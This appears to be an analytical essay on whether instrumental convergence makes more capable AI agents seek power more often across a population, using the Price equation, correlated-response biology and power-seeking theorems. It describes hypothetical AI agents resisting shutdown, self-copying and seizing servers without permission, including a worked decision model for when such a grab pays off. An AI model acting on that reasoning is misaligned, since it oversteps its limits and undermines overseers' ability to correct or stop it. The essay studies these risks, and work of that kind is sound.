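# Instrumental convergence as a source of correlation between capability and values in populations of AI agents

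## What is being claimed?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different ultimate aims will share some intermediate ones, because a few things help with almost any project. The standard examples are acquiring resources, staying in operation and gaining influence, which are together called power-seeking, whatever the motive. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the thesis mainly to predict what a single, very powerful machine would do. Applied to a population of AI agents, it suggests that more capable agents will be more likely to seek power, even if capability is unrelated to their ultimate aims.

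An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through many steps of its own choosing. Suppose one agent proves theorems and another sells shoes. While both are weak, the theorem prover works on the next lemma, the shoe seller answers the next customer, and neither plans far enough ahead for anything else to matter. If both become much more capable, their plans start to overlap. More computing power (compute) lets the theorem prover search for longer proofs and lets the shoe seller hold more conversations and forecast demand. Neither can pursue its goal if someone switches it off. Each now has a reason to acquire compute and to keep running, though their ultimate aims are as different as before.

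A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, such as proving theorems or selling shoes. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal, as acquiring compute would help with either of these. The claim is that in a population of agents with many different final goals, the more capable agents would seek compute and resist shutdown more often, but their final goals would be unrelated to how capable they are.

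### The two theses behind it

The argument originated with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a machine with harmless goals can still be harmful. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have certain "drives", defined as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would tend to model and improve themselves, clarify their goals and protect those goals from modification, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. His running example was a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) described how such a robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, all to play chess.

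The qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted" matters more for a population of agents than for a single agent. Developers might counteract the drives most strongly in their most capable systems. The correlation between capability and values could then vanish or reverse, even if Omohundro's reasoning is sound.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) paired this idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". An extremely intelligent system might aim only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The closest thing researchers can measure is capability, or how well an agent achieves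 goals across many tasks, for which they use benchmark scores. Capability here must mean skill and exclude the resources an agent already holds, because otherwise it would be correlated with power by definition.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, people in modern societies have no drive to file tax returns, even though filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal.

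The statistical claim rests mostly on Bostrom's remark that, other things equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental values it faces. This links power-seeking to capability without restricting final goals. But he then discussed a hypothetical superintelligence that far exceeds any human at this kind of reasoning, and his caveats apply more strongly to less capable agents. An agent that lacks the technology to turn raw resources into something useful may lose more than it gains by acquiring them. He added that the same may be true of agents competing with others of similar power, and that strategic complications among rivals might be important qualifications. Most agents in a population of AI agents are in situations like these.

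Within the thesis, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that certain things would help with many goals (goal realization) from the claim that many agents will pursue those things (goal pursuit). The first does not guarantee the second. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, yet he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. A correlation across a population depends on what agents do, so it requires goal pursuit. How far the theory supports goal pursuit is disputed. Thorstad argues that the leading defences fall short of what predictions of catastrophe require, while Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds an element of truth in the claim about power but perhaps limited predictive use.

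### Three readings of orthogonality

"Orthogonal" means at right angles in geometry, and many statisticians use it to mean uncorrelated. Partly for that reason, people use "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. One possible design for a highly intelligent agent whose goal is to count grains of sand would be enough to establish the thesis for that combination. He noted that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any goal one likes.

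Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on AI alignment, adds a strong form of the thesis, which says that no goal is harder to combine with intelligence than any other, apart from the difficulty of the goal itself. (The exception covers goals such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.) In the supporting thought experiment, aliens pay a fortune for every paperclip. People who wanted the money would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, so a mind that pursued paperclips for their own sake should be able to plan at least as well. The strong form would be false if such a mind could keep its goal only by reasoning badly about itself, and this made it less intelligent.

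Population-level orthogonality is the statistical claim that capability and final goals are uncorrelated among the agents that actually exist. Neither Bostrom's thesis nor the strong form entails it. Arbital explicitly leaves aside which kinds of AI a researcher would want to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who defend orthogonality, say in *Orthogonality*, on the If Anyone Builds It site that supplements their 2025 book, that any given method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others.

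An invented population of a hundred agents shows how the possibility claim can be true while the statistical claim is false.

| | Proves theorems | Sells shoes |
|---|---|---|
| More capable | 40 | 10 |
| Less capable | 10 | 40 |

All four combinations exist, so either goal can go with either level of capability. But four in five of the more capable agents prove theorems, compared with one in five of the less capable. The correlation is 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The cause could simply be that investors pay for large training runs in mathematics and small ones in retail. Conversely, goals and capability might be uncorrelated among today's agents even if some goal is impossible at a level of capability that nobody has yet built.

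If the strong form were false, that would affect the correlation between capability and values, though perhaps slowly. A commenter on the Arbital page, apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gave an example. Suppose the productivity of AI projects varies randomly by a factor of about two, and one project's choice of goal lowers its productivity by 5 per cent. That project would still beat a single rival in a single contest about 48 per cent of the time. The handicap matters more over longer periods, as luck averages out.

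Several critics of orthogonality are best read as attacking the statistical claim. Jessica Taylor's 2024 essay *The Obliqueness Thesis* raises the possibility that an agent exists mathematically for every pairing of intelligence and goals, but that some pairings are much more natural and likely than others. One of her reasons is that agents define their goals in terms of what they think the world contains, which changes as they become more intelligent. The forum essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes that a genius paperclip maximiser is possible but denies that realistic training and competition would tend to produce one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values more broadly, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Because this argument is about evolved intelligence,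 it bears more on which agents are likely to arise than on which could exist.

Investors' choices and changing world pictures could each produce a correlation between capability and final goals without instrumental convergence. Anyone who finds such a correlation among real agents still has to show what caused it.

### Which values?

Bostrom used "instrumental values" for things that agents pursue as means. In that sense, a theorem-proving agent and a shoe-selling agent share a value if both seek compute, and if convergence holds, values correlate with capability almost by definition. If "values" means final goals, convergence alone produces no correlation. The argument starts with agents whose final goals differ and doesn't involve any change in those goals, so a correlation would require another factor that favours some final goals over others.

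"Values" is also used more loosely to mean the dispositions that people see in an AI system's behaviour. Researchers can measure these without a theory of what causes them. For instance, they can put a model in a situation where it could block its own shutdown and record its propensity to do so, which is how often it blocks shutdown when it is able to. They can't infer the reason from this frequency alone. A model that blocks its shutdown might be pursuing continued operation for its own sake or as a means to finishing a task, or it might be repeating a pattern from its training text.

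*The Obliqueness Thesis* makes a similar point about people, who can switch between describing themselves as ultimately selfish and ultimately altruistic while behaving in much the same way. Most behaviour has to do with convergent instrumental goals, so it is weak evidence about which description is right. The stronger the convergence, the harder it is to infer final goals from behaviour. Definitions of misalignment similarly differ over whether it concerns goals or behaviour. Thorstad notes that some authors define it as having goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, and others as unintended behaviour.

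A person who loses a resource to the shoe seller may not care whether the agent pursued it as a final goal or an instrumental one. The difference matters a good deal for forecasting, because an instrumental goal lasts only while it is useful to the agent. A change in circumstances can remove it or bring it back, whereas a final goal would survive the change. Two researchers could also study the same agents and both be right when one reports that values rise with capability and the other reports that they do not, if the first counts instrumental goals as values and the second counts only final goals.

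### Which population?

The word "population" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the distinct models that developers have trained, or the copies of those models running at a given moment. Suppose ten models exist. Nine seldom seek power, and each runs as 1,000 copies. The tenth is more capable, often seeks power and runs as 91,000 copies. Frequent power-seekers then make up 10% of the models but 91% of the running copies.

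Models are a better unit than copies for measuring whether capability and power-seeking go together. Copies of one model are not independent evidence, so 91,000 of them still amount to one observation at that level of capability. Ten models may provide less evidence than ten independent observations if their developers used similar data and methods. Copies do matter when the question is what happens to the world, and it makes sense to weight them by the compute and influence each one commands. However, agents that seek and gain influence also gain weight, so the weighted average of power-seeking rises even if no agent has changed its behaviour.

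A population can also consist of lines of descent, in which each model gives rise to successors. Lines are the natural unit for studying change over time, but it is not obvious where one stops and another starts. Bostrom pointed out that software agents could duplicate themselves, swap memories and rebuild their own personalities, so a population of them might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. He suggested that, for some purposes, it would be better to distinguish them by their final values. By that criterion, a line whose final goal drifts has been replaced by a new member of the population.

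### From correlation to erosion

Gradual erosion is the loss of human values' influence over the world through many small changes rather than a single takeover. Much of the relevant literature calls a closely related worry gradual disempowerment. A correlation between capability and power-seeking would provide a mechanism for gradual erosion. People hand over work and decisions to AI agents, and they prefer capable ones. If the capable agents also gather resources and resist replacement, each round of adoption moves a little more influence to agents that tend to keep it, even though nobody chose them for that trait. In the discussion beneath the Arbital page, a commenter who seems to be Christiano raised the related possibility that systems which "simply want to reproduce and expand their own influence" have a fundamental advantage over systems that must keep working to hold their inner workings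 to some other goal. He offered this as one way orthogonality might fail, but thought it more important that nobody really understood the matter.

The argument for erosion depends on the answers to several questions. How can power-seeking rise with capability across agents if their final goals do not vary with capability? The Price equation helps make this question precise. It is an identity that splits the change in a population's average trait into a selection term and a transmission term. Does theory predict such a rise for the kinds of agents people build, and do tests of AI models find it? If so, does competition favor the agents that seek power or the ones people trust enough to keep using? Does selection on a means that all the agents share change which final goals survive? And how much of this is necessary for gradual erosion, given that human values might lose their influence to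 agents whose final goals never shifted?

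## How can power-seeking rise with capability when final goals do not?

Suppose each agent in a population has a capability c, a propensity to seek power s, and a final goal g, where g is 1 for goal A and 0 for goal B. The average of g is then the share of agents with goal A. Average s can rise with c while average g stays flat, because none of these determines the others. If people then favour the more capable agents, the population becomes more power-seeking, while its mix of final goals can stay the same.

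### Covariance

Covariance measures whether two traits tend to be above average together. Each agent's capability differs from the population average by some amount, positive or negative, and so does its power-seeking. The covariance, written Cov(c, s), is the average across agents of the product of these two differences. The product is positive for an agent that is above average on both traits or below average on both, and negative for an agent that is above average on one and below average on the other. Correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

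If average s is higher at each higher level of capability, Cov(c, s) is positive. That calculation doesn't involve the final goal. Cov(c, g) is zero whenever agents with goal A and agents with goal B are equally capable on average.

Power-seeking can rise with capability while final goals do not, as in an invented population with four equally common types of agent. The types combine capability (c) 1 or 2 with final goal (g) A or B. Whatever their goal, agents with capability 1 seek power in 10% of their opportunities (s = 0.1), and agents with capability 2 do so in 40% (s = 0.4). Average capability is 1.5 and average power-seeking is 0.25. Every agent is 0.5 from the average capability and 0.15 from the average power-seeking, and is either above both averages or below both, so Cov(c, s) is 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.075. Half the agents at each capability level have goal A, so Cov(c, g) is zero.

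A positive Cov(c, s) is limited evidence for instrumental convergence because it can come from a single goal. Suppose that capable agents with goal A still had s = 0.1, while capable agents with goal B had s = 0.7. The average among capable agents would still be 0.4 and the covariance would still be 0.075. Instrumental convergence predicts that power-seeking rises with capability under most goals, so testing it requires comparing more and less capable agents that share a goal.

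### The Price equation

The covariance describes a population at one moment. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, connects it to change over time. Suppose a type of agent makes up a share q of the population and has power-seeking s and fitness w. Fitness can be the number of copies or successors the type leaves or, as *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) defines it, the compute that people give its descendants. The population's average power-seeking is S = Σqs and its average fitness is W = Σqw, where Σ means "add up over all types".

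One round later, the type's share is qw/W. Its successors may also differ from it in power-seeking, by an amount Δs. The new average is therefore

S(new) = Σ(qw/W)(s + Δs)

Subtracting the old average S from both sides and multiplying by W gives

W × ΔS = (Σqws − W × S) + ΣqwΔs

The bracket is the average of w times s, minus the average of w times the average of s, which is another way to write Cov(w, s). The last sum is the average of wΔs. Dividing by W gives the Price equation:

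ΔS = Cov(w, s)/W + average(wΔs)/W

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation in nearly the same way, but first scales fitness so that its average is 1 and W drops out.

The selection term, Cov(w, s)/W, is the part of the change that occurs because some types become more common and others rarer. It is positive if power-seeking agents leave more copies than average, for whatever reason.

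The transmission term, average(wΔs)/W, measures the change that occurs because successors differ from their predecessors. It is zero when agents only make exact copies of themselves. When a developer retrains a model and releases the result as the next version, the term could be large and either positive or negative. It gives more weight to types that leave many successors, so a change to a widely used model affects the term more than the same change to an obscure one.

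The equation assumes that every new agent descends from an old one, which isn't true when a start-up trains a model from scratch. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith added a third term for such newcomers, as LaGatta (2022) recounts in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, and applying the equation to the AI industry would probably require that term.

### When people choose on capability alone

Suppose that fitness depends only on capability, along a straight line: w = a + bc. Here a is the fitness that every agent gets regardless, and b is the extra fitness for each unit of capability. A constant doesn't affect covariance, so Cov(w, s) is simply b times Cov(c, s). The same holds for the final goal. Writing G for the share of agents with goal A,

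ΔS = b × Cov(c, s)/W + transmission of s

ΔG = b × Cov(c, g)/W + transmission of g

When capability and goals are uncorrelated in a population, the selection term for G is zero, so selection does not change the mix of final goals. It still raises average power-seeking if b and Cov(c, s) are both positive. If b were negative because buyers preferred small, cheap agents, selection would instead lower average power-seeking.

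In the invented population, let fitness equal capability (a = 0, b = 1) and let every agent leave exact copies. Starting with 100 agents of each type, one round gives:

| Type | Power-seeking | Agents before | Agents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 1, goal A | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Capability 1, goal B | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Capability 2, goal A | 0.4 | 100 | 200 |
| Capability 2, goal B | 0.4 | 100 | 200 |

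Average power-seeking rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The formula gives the same increase, since 0.075 divided by the average fitness of 1.5 is 0.05. Goal A had 200 agents out of 400 and now has 300 out of 600, so its share stays at 50%.

A zero covariance between capability and final goals guarantees a stable mix of goals only if fitness rises in a straight line with capability. Suppose all the agents with goal A have capability 2, while half of those with goal B have capability 1 and half have capability 3. Both groups average 2, so Cov(c, g) is zero. If fitness were the square of capability, as it might be in a market where the best product takes most of the sales, average fitness would be 4 for goal A and 5 for goal B. Goal A's share would then fall from 50% to 44% in one round. When rewards are this uneven, the mix of goals is protected only if the whole distribution of capability is the same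 for each goal.

### Correlated response

The rise in power-seeking in this example is what biologists call a correlated response, a change in one trait caused by selection on another trait that varies with it. If larger animals survive better and tend to have longer tails, the survivors will have longer tails even if tails make no difference to survival. CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, an online supplement to a textbook on evolution, describes a real case among Galápagos finches. During a drought in 1977, the birds ate the small seeds first and then had to crack large ones. Heavier birds with deeper beaks survived better. The survivors' beaks were also longer, though there was no sign in the data that length itself had helped.

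Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to separate direct selection on a trait from indirect selection through correlated traits. Their method regresses fitness on all the measured traits together. This estimates direct selection, which is how much fitness changes with one trait when the others stay fixed. Indirect selection also shifts the trait, and each of the other traits contributes to it by the direct selection on that other trait multiplied by its correlation with the trait of interest.

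One of their two datasets covered 94 bugs, 39 alive and 55 dead, that Arnold collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. Holsinger (2017) goes through the numbers in *Selection on multiple characters*. With the other traits fixed, bugs with a larger thorax were more likely to survive, with a standardised coefficient of +0.58. Yet the survivors had, if anything, slightly smaller thoraxes. Selection for smaller wings was stronger (−0.74), and wing and thorax size were correlated at 0.71, so selection on wings alone contributed about −0.53 to the change in thorax size. Selection on two other body parts added a little in the same direction, which brought the total just below zero.

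In the bugs, indirect selection overcame direct selection in the opposite direction. The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose people penalise power-seeking, so that fitness in the four-type population is capability minus twice s. The weaker agents then have a fitness of 0.8 and the more capable ones 1.2, and average power-seeking still rises, from 0.25 to 0.28. The increase would stop only when the penalty, at more than three times s, had erased the capable agents' whole advantage. This is because the example contains no agent that is both capable and low in power-seeking. If developers could build some, even a modest penalty would favour them over equally capable rivals. The outcome therefore depends more on how strongly the two traits are correlated than on whether people approve of power-seeking.

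Correlated response also makes it hard to tell why a trait spreads. In the four-type population, power-seeking models can spread even though seeking power doesn't help them do so. Lande and Arnold's regression could reveal this only if some equally capable agents differed in power-seeking, and it would still not account for unmeasured traits.

Their method covers selection within a generation, separately from what the next generation inherits. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, regards this separation as a lasting legacy of their paper. For a single trait, breeders predict the change in the next generation's average by multiplying the shift that selection produces by the trait's heritability. Exact copies of a model inherit everything, so the whole shift from 0.25 to 0.30 carries over. If successors inherited only half of it, because developers trained them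 afresh on different data, the new average would be 0.275, and the transmission term in the Price equation would be −0.025.

Correlated responses occur in language models. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), charging agents for the text they produced also lowered their accuracy. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) reports another correlated response, this time within the training of a single model. The paper studies reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The population is the set of possible answers to each prompt, and an answer's fitness is the factor by which a training step multiplies its probability. A flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it, so the transmission term is zero for such traits.

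In one experiment, a model with about half a billion parameters was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. A suggestion that is right half the time is much better than a guess among four options, so answers that followed it tended to earn rewards. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The Price equation closely tracked the change in deference to suggestions. The experiment supports the covariance argument as a description of training, but it is not evidence that power-seeking goes with capability, because the trait studied was deference to suggestions.

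### From an identity to a forecast

The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any population that fits its definitions and rules out no outcome. Gardner discusses critics' comparison of the equation to a footballer who, asked how his team will win, says it will score more goals than the other side. He thinks the comparison is more favorable to the equation than the critics intended, since a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. But he agrees that the equation doesn't predict what will happen to any particular population. A prediction also requires specifying what determines fitness and how successors differ from their predecessors. In the four-type example, the figure of 0.30 follows from assuming that fitness equals capability and that copies are exact, neither of which comes from the equation.

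Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, give the best answer to the charge that the equation is empty. They argue that it is a tautology only when researchers calculate one side from the other, and that researchers can learn something by measuring each side separately. They did this with populations of self-copying computer programs, in which they could track every lineage. From the measurements, they could distinguish a strongly selected trait (how much information a program's code held about its environment) from a weakly selected one (the length of the code) and from a marker they had designed to have no effect. They also found that selection on a trait could change in strength during an experiment and even reverse direction.

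A correlation between capability and power-seeking could reverse as well. Holsinger warns that calculations over many generations assume that the covariances between traits stay constant. This assumption fails even in the four-type example, where the covariance shrinks towards zero as the weaker agents become rare. Average power-seeking rises to 0.30, then 0.34, then about 0.37, but it can never pass 0.4, because selection only changes how common the existing types are. Any further rise has to come from new agents with a higher propensity, and a new agent with a capability of 3 might have an s of 0.7 or of 0.05.

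If developers counteract Omohundro's drives, the effect appears in the transmission term. Suppose that in the first round developers reduce s from 0.4 to 0.3 in the successors of the more capable agents and leave the other successors unchanged. Selection still adds 0.05, but transmission subtracts about 0.067 because developers altered two thirds of the new population. Average power-seeking falls from 0.25 to about 0.23, even though customers still prefer the more power-seeking types.

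Finally, the correlation across the whole industry can differ from the correlation within each developer's models. Suppose one developer has models with capability 1 and 2, whose power-seeking is 0.2 and 0.1. Another has models with capability 3 and 4, whose power-seeking is 0.5 and 0.4. Within each developer, the more capable model seeks less power. Across all four models, however, the correlation between capability and power-seeking is about +0.7, because the second developer's models are higher on both. Those models might seek more power because the developers' training methods differ in ways that have nothing to do with capability.

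The pooled figure still matters, because total covariance is the sum of a part between groups and a part within them, and selection can act on either. If customers compare all four models and fitness equals capability, average power-seeking rises from 0.30 to 0.35. If each company keeps half the market and customers choose only between its two models, the average falls to about 0.29. The same preference for capability can therefore make the population more or less power-seeking, depending on whether customers switch between companies.

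## Does theory predict that more capable agents seek more power?

A hypothetical decision shows how greater capability could increase power-seeking without any change in final goals. An agent cares only about completing one task, which it does with probability 0.6. It can first try to acquire more resources, perhaps by taking over spare servers without permission, and this attempt succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, the agent's chance of completing the task rises to 0.9. If it fails, someone notices and stops the agent, and the chance falls to zero.

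Trying for the servers gives the agent an overall chance of 0.9 × p, which beats 0.6 only if p is greater than 2/3. An agent with p = 0.3 would have a chance of 0.27, so it leaves the servers alone, while an agent with p = 0.8 would have a chance of 0.72, so it tries for them. The two agents have the same final goal, and the weaker one considers the servers but correctly decides that they aren't worth the risk.

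Now suppose the agent also dislikes overstepping its limits, which subtracts 0.2 from the value of trying to acquire. It then acquires only if 0.9 × p − 0.2 is greater than 0.6, which requires p to be above about 0.89, so the agent with p = 0.8 abstains. If the penalty is 0.3 or more, even an acquisition that was certain to succeed would be no better than going straight to the task, so the agent never acquires, however capable it is.

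Capability can also reduce the need for resources. If the stronger agent could complete the task with probability 0.8 on its own, its threshold would be 0.89 even with no penalty for overstepping, and it would again abstain. And if the people guarding the servers improve as fast as the agents do, p does not change. In this example, power-seeking rises with capability only if capability improves the odds of acquiring resources by enough to outweigh any fall in the need for them and any rise in the penalty.

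### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied how agents behave across many goals. They used Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function gives each state a number and represents the agent's final goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

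They define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions R:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't change it. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

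Let the reward for each state be a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state leads only to itself, so its power is the average of one random draw, which is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to settle in gets the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4. An action is power-seeking, in this sense, if it leads to states with more power than the alternative does.

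The theorems are about "most reward functions", in an unusual sense of "most". Turner and colleagues take a reward function and create variants by shuffling which states get which rewards. One action is better than another for most reward functions if, whichever reward function they start with, it is better under at least as many variants as the other action is.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting argument with a simplified Pac-Man game. Pac-Man can go left and die immediately, or go right and end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit has it in the other four, so most of the assignments favor survival.

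Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an action is optimal for more reward functions than a rival action if the options it leaves open include a relabelled copy of the rival's. For agents that care only about their long-run average reward, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, as long as other places to settle are available. The definition of power alone doesn't imply that most reward functions favor the route to more power. In one of their examples, one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because going to the more powerful state is a detour for most goals in that world.

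The theorem covers finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and irregular randomness can break the symmetry that the proofs need. The bigger problem for the correlation with capability is that every agent in the theorem is optimal. It compares different goals at the maximum level of capability, so it can't show whether weaker agents seek less power.

### What happens with imperfect agents?

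Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to agents that are far from optimal. Their result requires the decision procedure to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing the goal it takes as input can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If every goal that leads to the smaller set can be shuffled into n different goals that lead to the larger set, with no overlaps, then goals that lead to the larger set outnumber the others by at least n to 1. Pac-Man has two fruit outcomes and one death outcome, so n is 2.

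Many decision procedures meet this condition, including some very bad ones. The table applies five to the Pac-Man example. The votes show how many of the six value assignments make survival more likely than death, and the last column gives the average chance of survival over all six.

| How the agent chooses | Votes for survival | Votes for death | Ties | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
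| Best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Usually the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Any outcome worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Random outcome | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |

The extension addresses the objection that real agents are never optimal. But it also weakens the case for a correlation between capability and power-seeking, because the average chance of survival is the same in every row. Each outcome gets each value equally often over the six assignments, so any procedure that depends only on the values will choose each outcome a third of the time. An agent that always picks its best outcome survives exactly as often as one that always picks its worst. If capability meant only skill at choosing among outcomes, its covariance with power-seeking would be zero here.

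In the table, though, even the random agent can reliably reach whichever outcome it picks, which a weak agent often can't do. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination, and their argument that power-seeking grows with capability depends on this difference.

They illustrate it with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects keys, swords and other items from a series of dangerous rooms. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room. No reward for collected items could change that, so it wasn't retargetable in that way. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. The agent may stay in the first room and take the key there if a key is worth more than a sword, but it leaves to get the sword if the two rewards are swapped.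 Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably be redirected to many more outcomes.

Based on such cases, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power in the real world. In 2022 they thought the reason agents weren't resisting shutdown was that the agents couldn't learn such complicated sequences of actions at all.

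This argument predicts that power-seeking *behaviour* rises with capability, but it is less informative about propensity. DQN stayed in the room because it was unable to leave. The server example partly fills this gap, because the weaker agent there is able to try and chooses not to. A researcher who pools the two kinds of case could report a strong correlation that mostly reflects what the weaker agents were unable to do.

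What counts as seeking power can also change with capability. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a world where going left leads to two end states that are easy to reach, and going right leads to three, two of which each require finding a single correct action among an astronomically large number. A limited agent can realistically reach only one end state by going right, so it has more options on the left, while an agent that knows the whole world has more on the right. A test that counted only going right as power-seeking would therefore misclassify a limited agent that went left to keep more options available.

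The agent in this example also gains power just by learning. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its power at the start is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy end states, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. A measure of power-seeking has to be based on what agents choose, because the power they *have* rises almost automatically with capability.

### Options that cannot be ranked

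Tarsney makes fewer assumptions about the world and the agent's goals. His agents move through decision trees, choosing whatever has the highest expected value under their goals, which are drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome in advance. He treats a position as more powerful if it gives the agent a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) to choose from.

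Suppose one position offers every lottery that another does, and some more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the first position. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or compute might roughly do, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival fits this scheme fairly well, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could normally get the same one by doing nothing.

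An agent like this will also accept a small enough risk to reach a position that extends its range in every direction. The server example has the same structure. Capability matters in Tarsney's framework when it lowers the risk of the attempt or increases what the agent can do afterwards.

Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. For example, an agent might have two options in a case with ten possible outcomes. Option 1 lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Option 2 lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

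Suppose an agent values one terrible outcome at 0 and every other outcome at 1. Its expected value is 1 from Option 1 and 11/12 from Option 2, so it chooses Option 1 to avoid the terrible outcome. A second agent values one outcome at 1 and every other outcome at 0. Its expected value is 1/9 from Option 1 and 1/4 from Option 2, so it chooses Option 2 for the better chance at the outcome it wants. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict both choices.

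The correlation between capability and power-seeking could therefore depend on which kind of power researchers measure. If most agents in a population are easy to please, the capable ones might become much better at blocking bad outcomes but show little interest in controlling everything else. Tests of shutdown resistance and tests of resource acquisition could then give different results for the same agents. Combining those results into one score would require assumptions about the agents' goals.

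The ranking problem matters less for agents that are close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected value can't be in a better position than this, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so an agent with a good chance of getting it will usually be tempted to try, unless its prospects are already very good or it would lose a lot by trying. Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in a world with many powerful actors, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power.

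This suggests that power-seeking may not rise steadily with capability. The relationship could be weak or irregular among agents that could make only modest gains, and much steeper near the top. Finding no correlation among today's agents would then be poor evidence about far more capable ones. But this also makes the theory harder to test, since it predicts least about the agents that researchers can study now. An agent's position relative to its rivals also matters more here than its benchmark score, because a very capable agent with equally capable rivals may have no better chance of near-absolute power than a weak agent with equally weak rivals.

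### From random goals to real agents

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that if an agent's desires are drawn at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards some kinds of choice but doesn't guarantee what a particular agent will do. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds a tendency to preserve options but denies that this makes disempowering humans likely. Disempowering humans might close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with, and an agent that tends to keep options open needn't maximize the chance that they stay open.

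A bias toward more powerful options supports claims about populations better than claims about a single agent. If an agent picks the more powerful option 55% of the time, an observer can't say much about its next choice. But among 10,000 agents with independently drawn goals, about 5,500 would pick it. Real agents are less independent than this, so a whole population could deviate from the expected figure in the same direction. The bias would also produce a correlation between capability and power-seeking only if it were stronger in more capable agents.

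Thorstad mainly argues against what he calls catastrophic goal pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things like power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. This claim is much stronger than goal realization (power would help with many goals) or goal pursuit (many agents will pursue power). For example, most people want to be paid, but almost nobody tries to take over the world.

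He argues that the theorems don't justify the step from option preservation to this third claim, and two of his objections also bear on whether capability and values are correlated. In one, he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Defenders could accept this, but then developers could remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, including when they face shutdown.

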